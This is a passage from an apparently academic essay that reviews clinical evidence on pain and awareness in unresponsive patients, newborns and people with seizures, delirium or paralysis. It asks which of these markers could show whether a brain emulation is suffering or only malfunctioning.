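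Five patients is a very small sample, and the finding is better evidence of awareness than of pain. Minimally conscious patients have less damage and notice more, so a widespread brain response could mean only that the shock got their attention. But the researchers knew that healthy people find the shock painful. A patient who consciously notices it, and has no known reason to be insensitive to pain, probably feels pain. The objection that a response may reflect only attention is much stronger when researchers infer pain from a scan without knowing what caused the brain activity.

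Results in vegetative patients vary more than this comparison suggests. In 2003, Jan Kassubek and colleagues found activity in the insula and cingulate cortex in a group of seven vegetative patients whose brains had been deprived of oxygen. One or two covertly aware patients can also go unnoticed in group results when most of the group is not aware.

Laser-evoked potentials can be measured at the bedside. A laser pulse heats a spot of skin so quickly that it activates almost only pain-sensing nerve fibres, and EEG records the brain's response. *Cortical Responsiveness to Nociceptive Stimuli in Patients with Chronic Disorders of Consciousness* (Naro, Russo and colleagues, 2015) reports laser tests on the faces of 23 vegetative patients, 15 minimally conscious patients and 15 healthy people. The laser first stimulated fast fibres, which carry sharp pain, and then slow fibres, which carry dull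 or burning pain.

Everyone showed an early wave, which Naro and colleagues attribute to sensory processing without awareness. All the healthy and minimally conscious people also showed the later, larger wave after fast-fibre stimulation, but only 10 of the 23 vegetative patients did. Six others showed it only after slow-fibre stimulation, and seven never did. Testing only the fast fibres would have missed the six patients whose brains could produce this response after slow-fibre stimulation.

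Naro and colleagues conclude that doctors should consider the possibility of pain in every vegetative patient. This is a sensible precaution, but the waves are weak evidence of pain. The researchers themselves say the later wave depends on salience and is not a marker of pain-related thought. It did not correlate with patients' scores on the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised or the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. The slow-fibre pulses were also so mild that healthy people rated them between barely detectable and slightly painful.

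### Brain responses in newborns

Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015), in *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, scanned ten adults and ten babies less than a week old while pressing a blunt pin against the foot. Of the 20 brain regions active in adults, 18 were also active in the babies. The exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which help attach emotional meaning to events.

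The babies' brains also seemed more sensitive. The strongest force used on them activated 14% of the brain. In adults, the same force activated less than 1%, and four times that force activated 9%. The babies' thinner skin could explain some of this difference. In adults, 11 regions became significantly more active as the force increased, but none did in the babies, who received only three levels of force.

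Goksan and colleagues infer that a baby's experience of pain probably resembles an adult's. They acknowledge that inferring feelings from active brain regions is risky. The salience research adds to this concern, because the babies' brain activity would overlap with adults' in much the same way if the pin had startled them without hurting them.

Duff and colleagues applied Wager's signature to brain scans of two groups of newborns, 37 in total. The babies' brain responses matched the signature in both groups, though the result was only barely significant in the first (p = 0.048, compared with 0.001 in the second). A second signature, which reflects influences such as expectation and context, appeared only in adults. Babies may therefore process a painful stimulus much as adults do, but without the expectations that shape adult pain.

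The study did not test whether the match in babies was specific to pain. Duff and colleagues tried signatures for negative emotion, social rejection and seeing others in pain only on the adults, and found no match. The forces were so mild that they did not upset the babies or produce a measurable score on clinical pain scales. The signature may therefore detect pain that behaviour does not show, or nociception that the babies hardly felt.

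Scanning sick babies is rarely practical, so Hartley and colleagues developed an EEG version in 2017. They recorded newborns' responses to a heel prick and extracted a typical wave, which appears at the top of the head about half a second after the stimulus. They then scored new recordings by how strongly this wave appeared. The wave appeared after painful stimuli but not after touches, sounds or flashes, and it shrank when they numbed the skin with an anaesthetic cream. It therefore depends on signals from pain-sensing nerves. Like a pain score that falls after a local anaesthetic, this does not establish that the baby felt pain.

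### The sucrose trial

Nurses often give newborns a little sugar solution before a heel prick because it lowers their pain scores. In a 2010 *Lancet* trial, Rebeccah Slater and colleagues tested this by randomly giving 59 babies either sucrose or sterile water two minutes before a heel prick they needed anyway. They had usable EEG recordings from 44 of the babies.

| | Sucrose (20 babies) | Water (24 babies) |
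|---|---|---|
| Average score on the Premature Infant Pain Profile | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| No change in facial expression | 7 babies | 0 babies |
| Average size of the pain-related brain response | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The pain scores differed significantly, but the brain responses did not. The leg's withdrawal reflex was about the same in both groups too.

Slater and colleagues concluded that sucrose might not be an effective painkiller. On this reading, the sweet taste relaxes the baby's face without reducing the pain, and nurses who rely on the score would be withholding proper pain relief from babies who need it. The unchanged reflex fits this interpretation, because a drug that blocked nociception in the spinal cord should have weakened the reflex.

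Alternatively, sucrose may have made the prick less unpleasant without changing the sensation. Patients given morphine sometimes say that they still feel the pain but it no longer bothers them, and asymbolia shows that people can feel pain without finding it unpleasant. The EEG response may reflect only the arrival of a striking signal. If so, it would stay the same in a baby who was less distressed, and the baby's face would be a better guide to distress.

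The trial cannot show which reading is right, because nobody has established which measure tracks distress in babies. It was also small enough to have missed a modest effect of sucrose on brain activity. It does give good reason not to rely on sucrose alone for painful procedures, since sucrose has not been proved to block nociception in the infant brain. But it would be a mistake to treat the EEG as the true measure of pain simply because it records brain activity.

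Researchers could learn more from adults, who can rate a pain's intensity and unpleasantness separately. If a treatment lowered only the unpleasantness ratings and the EEG response stayed the same, the second interpretation would become more plausible. This is a proposal drawn from the clinical evidence, and the result might not hold for newborns.

### Whether felt distress needs a cortex

Nearly all these measures record activity in the cortex. Goksan and colleagues call cortical activity "a fundamental requirement" for an experience to be painful. If that is wrong, the lack of a cortical response would not be evidence that pain is absent.

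Some evidence supports the cortical view. Bonin and colleagues note that electrical stimulation of the posterior insula and the neighbouring operculum can cause pain. Activity in the anterior cingulate changes with how unpleasant a pain feels. An analogy with vision also supports the view. People who lose the primary visual cortex generally report seeing nothing in the affected part of their visual field, even when structures below the cortex still guide their responses to objects there. Reflexes and cries might likewise continue without any feeling of pain.

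The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that basic emotions arise in older structures deep in the brain. Electrical stimulation of these structures produces organised fear, rage or distress calls in animals, and animals will work to switch off some of this stimulation. Rats whose cortex is removed soon after birth still play with each other. A few human patients have reported terror during stimulation of the midbrain, but they had a cortex, so the midbrain may have produced the terror by activating the cortex. That explanation can't apply to the rats' play, but rats can't report what they feel.

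Björn Merker's 2007 paper *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* added evidence from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cortex before birth. Merker spent a week with five such children and their families. The children were awake and responsive to their surroundings. They smiled and laughed when they seemed pleased, and fussed, arched their backs and cried when they did not. Merker proposed that the upper brainstem brings together sensation, motivation and action, and that this is enough for a basic form of consciousness.

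Defenders of the cortical view reply that many of these children keep some cortex, and that a brainstem which develops without one may take over functions it would not otherwise have. The evidence is entirely behavioural, so it has the same weakness as a grimace in a vegetative patient. Still, these children respond to people and events in ways that are hard to dismiss as simple reflexes. Their behaviour makes it hard to be certain that feeling needs an intact cortex, though it is less of a problem for the view that a little cortex may be enough.

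Marshall Devor and Mark Baron propose in their "Brainstem Theory of Consciousness" that the experience of pain itself arises in the brainstem. Bonin and colleagues summarise the main arguments for this view. Stimulating most of the pain matrix does not cause pain, whereas stimulating the visual cortex makes people see flashes of light. Destroying the insula does not abolish pain, and some strokes in the cortex make it worse. Pain is also so important for survival that it probably evolved before the cortex expanded.

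The argument from stimulation has exceptions in the insula and operculum. The evolutionary argument is weaker still, because the cortex may have taken over an older function, as it seems to have done with much of human vision. Devor's experiments provide more direct evidence. Injecting a tiny amount of anaesthetic into one small area of a rat's brainstem puts the whole animal into a state like general anaesthesia. This shows that the area controls consciousness, but it could do so by switching the cortex on and off.

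This evidence leaves open where distress arises, but it justifies less confidence in negative results, because scalp EEG hardly detects the brainstem and fMRI images its small nuclei poorly, as they lie close to pulsing blood vessels. According to Bonin and colleagues, nobody has studied how these nuclei contribute to pain in unresponsive or locked-in patients. The midbrain and thalamus responded in all 15 vegetative patients Laureys studied. On the cortical view this response is nociception, while on a brainstem view it might be part of pain itself.

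The clinical dispute bears on which parts of a brain an emulation would need in order to suffer. If Merker is right, a faithful emulation of the brainstem and neighbouring structures might be capable of distress without any cortex, though this is an inference from the clinical dispute.

### Distress other than pain

Brain measures of fear, panic, grief or loneliness are far less developed than measures of pain. Researchers have trained signatures for social rejection and for the negative emotion that unpleasant pictures cause, and Feng Zhou and colleagues published one for fear in 2021. Like the pain signature, these were all built with data from healthy adults who could rate what they felt. Most also depend on looking at pictures, which an unresponsive patient may be unable to do.

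A pain signature cannot fill this gap. In Wager's breakup experiment, it could not distinguish people looking at a former partner from people looking at a friend (56% correct, about chance), although seeing the former partner made them feel much worse. That is useful in a test for pain, but it means that a patient could be frightened or grieving and still have a low score.

The published work on unresponsive patients is almost entirely about pain, partly because researchers can give a measured shock and compare the brain before and after it, but cannot ethically terrify a patient to study fear. Guldenmund and colleagues mention that minimally conscious patients respond more to a crying baby or a familiar voice than to meaningless noise, but this does not show whether the patient was upset or comforted. The only direct evidence of fear may come from asking the few patients who can answer in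 a scanner or by EEG whether they are afraid.

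## Which markers would carry over to an emulation

Nobody has tried any of these instruments on an emulation of a human brain, so any claim about what they would need in a test run is an inference from how they work in patients. But researchers have calculated one of them, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), in simplified whole-brain simulations.

### What each instrument would need

In the table, the donor is the person whose brain the emulation copies.

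| Instrument | What the emulation would need | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Command-following test | Working hearing and language, or commands fed in as simulated nerve input; a computed scan or EEG | A fault in hearing, language or memory gives the same blank result as a lack of awareness |
| Yes-or-no questions | The same, plus memory of the code | The emulation may have lost the donor's memories |
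| PCI | A simulated pulse and a record of the response | The 0.31 threshold comes from EEG on human heads |
| Local-global test | Sounds or nerve input, and a computed EEG | The sounds must follow the emulation's own clock |
| Resting EEG | A computed EEG | Frequencies must be in the emulation's own time |
| Glucose metabolism (PET) | Simulated energy use | Developers may leave metabolism out |
| Pain signature | A computed blood-oxygen signal | The weights come from healthy adults |
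| Pain scales | A simulated face, voice and body | Without a body, a score of zero means nothing |
| Pain score before and after a painkiller | The same, plus simulated drug receptors | A wiring diagram does not show receptors |

To give a spoken command, developers could simulate an ear that turns sound into nerve impulses, or make the simulated auditory nerve fire directly. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve in deaf people with only a couple of dozen electrodes. Most adults need weeks or months of practice to understand speech through one, so an emulation with imperfect input might fail a command-following test at first even if it was aware.

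Developers might train a separate network to translate the emulated brain's activity into movements of a simulated face, much as Tuthill and colleagues joined a worm's wiring to a fly's body. That network could produce lifelike grimaces whatever the emulated brain was doing.

### Computing a scan from simulated neurons

An emulation has no scalp and no blood, so developers would have to calculate what an electrode or a scanner would have picked up. Modellers already calculate both signals from simulated brain activity. *COALIA*, a computational model of human EEG, represents the brain as 66 regions of cortex and a thalamus. It uses a model of the head, with different electrical conductivities for brain, skull and scalp, to determine how strongly each region's activity affects the voltage at each of 257 electrodes. The simulated EEG is the sum of the regions' activity, weighted by these effects.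 *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (Sacha, Tesler and colleagues, 2025) computes scanner signals by combining the firing rates in 68 regions with a standard curve for how blood flow responds to nerve activity.

Developers can read every simulated neuron, but they would still need to convert that activity into a blurred signal, because the thresholds and signatures exist only for blurred signals. The weights in Wager's pain signature, for example, apply to cubes of tissue in a scan, not to individual cells. The conversion also adds errors, since a wrong blood-flow curve could change a pain score without any change in the simulated neurons.

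### Time inside the emulation

The existing network of 86 billion simplified neurons ran at least 65 times slower than real time. At that speed, 30 seconds of imagined tennis would take over half an hour by the laboratory's clock, and a rhythm of 10 cycles per second would be recorded as about 0.15 cycles per second. Tests must therefore use the emulation's own time for everything that depends on timing, including the gaps between sounds and the length of each imagery block.

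*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience. If so, a slow run could contain as much distress as a fast one, spread over more time.

An emulation's processes can also run at the wrong speed. Gaglioti, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics*, simulated 998 brain regions with connections taken from human scans. With the software's default settings, the main rhythm was 21.6 cycles a second. After tuning, it was 11.7, within the alpha range typical of relaxed wakefulness. Most of the change came from one setting that slowed every process to 0.6 times its original speed, which by itself would give about 13 cycles a second. Slowing every process equally doesn't change the order of events, but it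 would change the result of a marker based on frequency bands.

### What developers can do that doctors cannot

Developers can read every variable in an emulation, including activity in the brainstem, where some researchers think distress arises. But nobody has established which pattern of activity in individual brainstem cells accompanies distress in people who can report it, so developers would have no calibration group for these readings.

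Researchers can also save the emulation's state and run it again from the same point. They could run the same second with and without a magnetic pulse and subtract one run from the other, instead of averaging the responses to many pulses as they do with patients.

This comparison could be too exact. In many networks a tiny difference keeps growing until the two runs no longer match anywhere. Nearly every place and moment would then count as responding to the pulse, and the index would no longer measure what it measures in patients. Copying the clinical procedure and varying the background activity would be safer, as Gaglioti and colleagues did by starting each of 200 trials from a different random state.

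Repeating runs may also be a moral problem. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a conscious program produce twice as much experience as one. On that view, running a painful test 200 times to get a cleaner result would cause 200 times as much pain as running it once.

### Using the donor's own recordings

If researchers record the donor's brain activity before the brain is scanned for emulation, they can compare the emulation with the donor instead of a group. In a scanner, the donor could imagine playing tennis and walking through their house. Researchers could also measure the donor's PCI awake and asleep, and record the brain's response while the donor rates painful heat. The donor could practise a yes-or-no code too, which an emulation with intact memory might still know.

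Individual recordings matter because people differ so much, for example in how painful they find the same stimulus. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* (Goldman, Kusch and colleagues, 2023) describes models built from the brain wiring of two healthy people. The models differed in their slow rhythms and in the settings at which they switched between wake-like and sleep-like activity. Two people are only enough for a demonstration, but the differences suggest that a group average could be wrong for a particular emulation.

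Donor recordings have limits too. Nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain, so the comparison would have to rely on coarse signals, which a faulty emulation might match by luck. The recordings would also cover only states that researchers could ethically produce, which could include moderate heat pain but not agony or terror, the states developers would most want to recognise.

### From marker to experience

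Even a perfectly measured marker is evidence about an emulation's experience only with the help of an argument:

1. In human brains, the marker goes together with a certain kind of experience.
2. The emulation preserves the structure that makes them go together.
3. Experience depends on that structure and not on living tissue.

If all three claims are true, the marker should go together with the same kind of experience in the emulation.

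Parts of this argument are already in the literature. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that if experience depends on a system's internal causal organisation, then any system with the same organisation has the same experience, even if people call it a simulation. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, a forum post, similarly argues that tormenting an emulation would be as wrong as tormenting a human. Both assume a working emulation. Applying the argument to a faulty test run is an inference from the clinical evidence.

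The clinical evidence for the first claim is good for a high PCI, disputed for pain signatures, and almost absent for fear.

### Complexity in simulated brains

Whole-brain simulations show what can happen when researchers apply a marker to something other than a living brain. These models are far simpler than emulations because they use a few equations for the average activity of each brain region rather than modeling individual neurons. Researchers estimate the connections between regions from brain scans. One such model, *COALIA*, has 1,060 equations and produced a minute of simulated EEG in 49 seconds on one ordinary computer and 72 seconds on another.

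Modellers stimulate one region, record how the activity spreads, and calculate PCI much as they would for a patient. The table gives the published values.

| Model | Setting | PCI in the model | PCI in a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALIA | Wake-like | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| COALIA | Sleep-like | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Gaglioti and colleagues | Tuned to resemble the waking brain | 0.54 | – |
| Gaglioti and colleagues | Software's default | 0.39 | – |

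The agreement in the first two rows is close, but COALIA uses a simplified rule that counts the strongest 20% of values as the response instead of testing each one against the activity before the pulse. Gaglioti and colleagues warn that comparing their values with published ones is unreliable, because PCI depends heavily on how researchers record and process the signal. For example, their default model responded only briefly and near the stimulated region, but its value of 0.39 is still above the clinical threshold of 0.31.

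Goldman and colleagues switched their 68-region model between wake-like and sleep-like activity by changing a single number, which controls how much excitatory neurons tire after firing. The regions fire irregularly and independently when these neurons tire little, but alternate together between activity and near silence, as in deep sleep, when the neurons tire a lot. PCI dropped sharply between the two highest of the four values tested. Later work with this kind of model, *Characterizing sleep stages through the complexity--weighted-entropy plane in human intracranial data* (2025), cautions that the number's values span a range from wake-like to sleep-like dynamics and do not represent actual sleep stages.

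Sacha and colleagues extended the method to anaesthesia, with 60 runs for each condition. They simulated propofol by lengthening inhibitory signals between neurons, and ketamine and xenon by shortening excitatory ones. PCI was clearly lower in both types of simulated anaesthesia, and in simulated deep sleep, than in simulated wakefulness.

That result matches the effects of propofol and xenon in people, but not of ketamine, which leaves PCI high. The same simulated condition did reproduce another effect of ketamine: unlike propofol, it does not make brain activity follow the anatomical wiring more closely. A model can therefore match a human state on one marker but not on another. Anyone who relied on PCI here would have judged the ketamine state unconscious, although people dream in it.

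None of these papers suggests that the models are conscious, and few people would believe that a thousand equations running on a desktop computer are. If the models are not conscious, every wake-like run with a high PCI is a false positive. One could reply that they are slightly conscious. Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories, read literally, would allow some consciousness in extremely simple systems, but they think significant consciousness requires significant computation and complexity.

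These false positives are not a good reason to distrust PCI in patients. A patient's brain was conscious before the injury, and in human brains a complex response comes with many other features that the models leave out. But a high PCI would be very weak evidence that an emulation is conscious, because a far cruder model with no experience could score as high. An EEG that looks awake would also be very weak evidence, since COALIA produces one too.

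PCI may still be useful for comparing two states of the same emulation. If developers had other grounds to think an emulation could be conscious, a fall in its PCI from the donor's waking value to the donor's deep-sleep value would suggest that it had lost consciousness. This is an inference from the simulations, and the ketamine result shows how it could go wrong.

### Why faulty runs are the hardest case

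Developers most need markers in early runs, when the emulation may be unable to say how it feels. These runs also have undiscovered faults, so developers have the least reason to believe that the emulation preserves the relevant structure. If a later emulation matched its donor in every test, developers could ask it how it felt and have some reason to trust the answer.

Brain injury raises a similar doubt about patients, but their surviving neurons are still living human neurons. An error in an emulation can affect every cell or synapse of a certain type at once, as when synapses were too strong in Minnick and colleagues' fly network. Nobody has calibrated a marker on brains with faults like that.

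A fault can also raise a marker. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) tried a version of PCI on artificial agents trained to do tasks. Agents with a shared bottleneck scored lower, although they should have been more integrated, and disordered activity in less organised agents could raise the score. These agents are not models of brains, so the result may not apply to emulations.

An emulation only has to preserve whatever structure matters for experience, so it need not be perfectly faithful. Kanai and Ma define that structure partly by how each component would respond if another were disturbed. Two systems can produce the same output without sharing that structure. For example, a giant table listing the right response to every possible history of inputs would behave exactly like a brain but have none of its internal mechanisms.

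Researchers could therefore use magnetic pulses to stimulate several places in the donor's brain, then stimulate the same places in the emulation and compare where and when each response spreads. A detailed match would be much stronger evidence of fidelity than a matching PCI, because two very different responses can have the same PCI. This proposal is an inference from Kanai and Ma's definition and the clinical procedure.

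Answering questions is the most trustworthy of these markers, because random faults are very unlikely to produce a long series of correct answers about the donor's life. A fault could more easily produce pain markers, by directly activating the simulated insula or facial muscles. If developers had not supplied the answers, success would also be evidence that the emulation had preserved the donor's language, memory and attention. But a badly faulty emulation may lack these abilities, so it is more likely to fail this test than any other, even if it is suffering.

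### Whether experience needs living tissue

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Bostrom and Shulman accept this and conclude that "sufficiently high-fidelity human brain emulations would be conscious". Their conclusion applies to a finished emulation and leaves open what a faulty one would feel.

The best-known argument for functionalism about silicon is a thought experiment developed by the philosopher David Chalmers, among others. The neuroscientist Seth summarises it before criticising it in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. In it, surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Replacing a single cell seems unlikely to affect consciousness, so it is hard to say when consciousness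 would disappear. If it faded gradually, the person would go on describing rich experiences while having fewer and fewer. The easiest way to avoid this strange result is to accept that the silicon brain is conscious.

The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. If experience depends on living tissue, it would change during the replacement, and the person might not notice. Other critics doubt that silicon parts could behave exactly like neurons. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some nerve impulses also seem to protect the cell from a build-up of harmful molecules, which ties signalling to metabolism.

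The objections about nitric oxide and metabolism are mainly doubts about how accurately an emulation would copy the brain. Developers could try to simulate both if they turned out to matter. Block's objection is more serious because it would apply even to a perfect copy.

### The physical computer in integrated information theory

The replacement argument also concerns silicon parts wired together like neurons. An emulation would more likely be a program on an ordinary computer, where a few processors update billions of simulated neurons in turn. Integrated information theory treats these two cases very differently because it holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another in a way that cannot be reduced to the effects of separate pieces.

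The causal structure of the chips therefore matters, not that of the simulated neurons. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that an ordinary computer would probably break up into many small parts without meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran, whereas a silicon brain whose physical connections closely resembled those of a natural brain would be conscious. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a critique of the theory, notes that Giulio Tononi, who proposed it, and Christof Koch deny that even a flawless digital simulation of a human brain would be conscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) is slightly more cautious, concluding that such computers would experience nothing, or at least nothing resembling human experience.

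*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a worked example in which a standard computer simulates a simple integrated system. The computer's own causal structure is fundamentally different from the system's. This shows what the theory implies but not that the theory is true. The paper says the outcome of the dispute will depend on how well each theory explains human consciousness.

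If the theory is right, markers computed from simulated neurons are not evidence of experience in an emulation on an ordinary computer. This includes PCI, even though Casali derived it from the same idea of integration. Researchers would have to examine the hardware instead. If the hardware had brain-like physical connections, the markers could count as evidence.

Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory because it allows a system to have almost any amount of consciousness regardless of its psychological abilities. They think a theory of consciousness should help explain why people talk about consciousness at all. This is a strong objection for anyone who thinks experience causes people's reports of it, but defenders of integrated information theory accept that it separates experience from function.

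### Biological views

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious. Living cells constantly rebuild themselves and regulate their internal conditions, and Seth thinks experience grows out of this process. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, and a simulated brain would likewise produce experience only if computation is enough for experience. Seth doubts that computation is enough but does not claim to have disproved it.

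Seth links the pleasant or unpleasant character of emotions to the brain's regulation of the body, so on his view an emulation with no living body to regulate would lack the basis of distress, even if every pain marker was positive. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* holds instead that an emulation does not need to simulate bodily processes to have mental states that matter. But even on a functionalist view, leaving out the body could change those states. A human brain normally receives constant signals from the heart, lungs and gut, and the donor's recordings would contain no example of a brain without those signals.

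Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must identify the causal structure it lacks. According to integrated information theory, the missing structure is the physical connections in the hardware, and according to Seth, it is the self-maintenance of living matter. Nobody has shown that either is necessary for experience, nor have functionalists shown that simulated structure is enough.

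Testing the emulation cannot settle whether functionalism is right, because the same program would give the same readings either way. A person's confidence in functionalism therefore limits how confident any marker can make them that the emulation is in pain. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that a program on an ordinary computer can feel anything could not become more than 40% confident that the emulation was in pain, even if its pain signature matched the donor's in every detail.

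## Telling a suffering emulation from a malfunctioning one

An early emulation that behaves strangely may be malfunctioning, suffering, both or neither. It is malfunctioning if its activity departs from that of the brain it copies, whether or not it feels anything. It is suffering if it feels something bad, which could happen even if it copies the brain perfectly. Developers therefore need to assess malfunction and suffering separately.

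The table shows clinical counterparts for the four combinations. For a person, "malfunction" means the brain is working abnormally. The comparison with emulations is an inference from the clinical evidence and assumes that an emulation can feel something.

| | Distress | No distress |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A seizure felt as terror; most delirium; some catatonia | A convulsion with loss of awareness; crying without sadness; probably most akinetic mutism |
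| No malfunction | Waking during surgery under a paralysing drug | Resting comfortably |

A patient who wakes during surgery still has some anaesthetic in the brain, so the comparison with an emulation is not exact. But we would expect someone with a healthy brain to be terrified in that situation. An emulation in the same position could be terrified and still pass every test of fidelity.

### Crying without sadness

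People with pseudobulbar affect burst into tears or laughter that does not match what they feel. An episode lasts seconds to minutes and ends abruptly. Afterwards patients can explain that they were not sad, though many are embarrassed. *Pseudobulbar Affect* (De Faria Sousa and Espinosa, 2025) describes the condition as a loss of control over expression. A centre in the brainstem coordinates the face, voice and breathing during crying, and other parts of the brain normally inhibit it. If disease weakens that control, the centre can set off crying by itself.

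The condition is common, with estimates ranging from 10 to 49% across neurological diseases. For amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, *Definitions, phenomenology, diagnosis, and management of the disorders of laughter and crying* combines 15 studies with 3,906 patients and reports a rate of 27.4%. These figures probably include some people who were sad when they cried, because the usual questionnaires mostly measure lability, in which real emotions come out too strongly.

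Someone observing the brain during an episode would see activity in the circuits that drive sobbing, tears and flushing, so the bodily signs would seem to confirm the facial ones. The observer might also notice weak connections from the cortex and cerebellum to the brainstem, but these would show only that the patient could be crying without feeling sad. Doctors know that the sadness is missing because patients tell them.

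### Seizures with and without fear

A generalised convulsion can look like agony. It often begins with a loud cry because the chest muscles contract and force air through the throat. The person loses awareness and later remembers nothing. An observer would see abnormal, synchronised activity across most of the brain.

Patients experience other seizures as fear. In *Ictal fear of death with preserved context dependent speech and postictal amnesia*, Saouda, Kassem-Scott and colleagues (2026) describe a blind man of 27 who screamed during his seizures that he was about to die and begged people to hold him. He spoke Urdu or English to his mother and only English to the staff. He also mentioned his dead sister, warning his mother that she would lose him too. Doctors recorded four of these seizures. He remembered none of them afterwards and was astonished to hear himself on the video.

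When a nurse came in, he switched languages and asked her whether she could see him shaking, so his pleas are unlikely to have been automatic, as the cry at the start of a convulsion is. He was probably terrified, but a doctor who only asked him afterwards would have concluded that he was not.

His EEG showed a rhythm of about 7 cycles a second over the right side of the head, which grew stronger and slowed to about 2. A neurologist would recognise a seizure from this but could not tell that it was frightening. In three of the four seizures, he started speaking about five to ten seconds before the EEG changed, perhaps because scalp electrodes miss activity deep in the brain.

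Developers could see activity deep in an emulation, but they would still need to know which regions to monitor. An alarm based on one region would miss some people who feel fear during seizures. The obvious region to monitor is the amygdala, a structure in the temporal lobe that helps process threats, but *Occipital Lobe Epilepsy With Ictal Fear* reports a patient whose amygdala did not become active during seizure fear, according to electrodes inside the brain. *The localization and lateralization of fear aura and its surgical prognostic value* found that seizures starting with fear arose mostly in the temporal and frontal lobes, but began further back in two patients.

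### Delirium that patients remember as terrifying

Delirium is a sudden state of confusion, common in older people after surgery or during an infection. For *The subjective experiences of patients recovering from delirium in acute geriatric care*, Tietgen, Behnen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 77 hospital patients after their delirium had passed. Sixty-six remembered being confused, and 52 (67.5%) said they had been afraid or anxious. Some called the fear "terrifying" or "inhuman". One had believed the hospital was a fake and its staff were murderers. Of the 29 interviewed again three months later, ten were still distressed or feared another episode.

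These patients had all recovered enough to be interviewed, so they may not be typical. Only six had the quiet form of delirium, in which people move and respond less, and which most resembles an unresponsive emulation. But ratings made at the time give a similar figure. In *Validation of the 4AT for assessing recovery from delirium*, patients were distressed in 217 of 343 assessments during delirium (63%), compared with 7 of 28 after recovery.

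Delirium usually slows the EEG, so an observer would easily see that the brain was working badly, but the slowing would not show what the patient was going through. About a third of Tietgen's patients remembered some moments as bizarre or even funny.

### Silence with and without fear

People with akinetic mutism hardly move or speak, although they are not paralysed. The cause is usually damage to circuits between the frontal lobes and deeper structures that help start actions. They often remain conscious and may follow things with their eyes (Lyndon, 2025). *Episodically Remitting Akinetic Mutism Following Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* describes a man who answered questions and obeyed simple commands but did nothing on his own, not even eat. He stared blankly and seemed to have no emotions. After several seizures his personality returned for a while, and during one of these periods he asked about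 the sale of his fishing boat.

Few such patients recover enough to say what it was like. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described one woman who did. She explained that she had not spoken because she had nothing to say. Her account suggests that she was not in distress, but it is one person's memory. An observer would see the brain respond to sights and sounds, with little activity in the circuits that start actions.

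Catatonia can look much like akinetic mutism from outside. In *Catatonia Psychopathology and Phenomenology in a Large Dataset*, Dawkins, Cruden-Smith and colleagues (2022) searched the records of 1,456 patients in London, who were most often mute, immobile or withdrawn. Only 68 records included the patient's own account, and 35% of those expressed fear. The proportion in the other 1,388 could be quite different, since staff may have been more likely to write down a dramatic account. An observer who looked only at the motor system could easily confuse a frightened catatonic patient with someone who has akinetic mutism and feels very little.

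Patients who wake under a paralysing drug can't move, but their brains may keep sending commands to do so. In a large British audit, patients reported being aware during about 1 in 8,000 operations with a paralysing drug and 1 in 136,000 without one. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* reports that they found the paralysis worse than any pain, and that only patients who had received these drugs suffered psychological trauma. The anaesthetist Jaideep Pandit, who wrote the paper, thinks the paralysis itself may rouse the brain. Normally the cortex receives a copy of each motor command and compares it with feedback from the body. If no feedback arrives, the mismatch could wake the cortex further. This is a hypothesis, and applying it to emulations is an inference, but it suggests that developers could look for repeated attempts to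 move that get no feedback in an emulation without a body.

The audit could count only patients who remembered waking, as the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Patient experiences and psychological consequences of AAGA* acknowledges. In an international study of young adults, about 1 in 10 responded to a command after the anaesthetist inserted the breathing tube, and none remembered doing so (University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022)). *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* reports no evidence that such forgotten episodes cause psychological harm, but this does not show how the patients felt at the time.

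EEG measures can fail to detect awareness in paralysed people. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues recorded six volunteers in three conditions: awake and able to move, awake but paralysed, and paralysed under deep sedation. They trained a program to distinguish ordinary wakefulness from sedation, then tested it on five-second pieces of EEG from the awake but paralysed volunteers. Using Lempel-Ziv complexity, the program classified none of the pieces as aware. Using the strength of the alpha rhythm, it classified 93% as aware, though with only six volunteers the uncertainty interval runs from 44 to 97%.

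The complexity measure uses the same kind of compression as the perturbational complexity index, but Halder and colleagues applied it to the resting EEG, without a magnetic pulse, so the result is not evidence against the index. The likely explanation is that electrical signals from the muscles make a normal waking EEG more irregular, and the drug removed those signals. An EEG computed from simulated neurons contains no muscle signals, so we infer that a measure that partly depends on them could classify a fully awake emulation as unconscious.

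### Sandberg's remark about seizures

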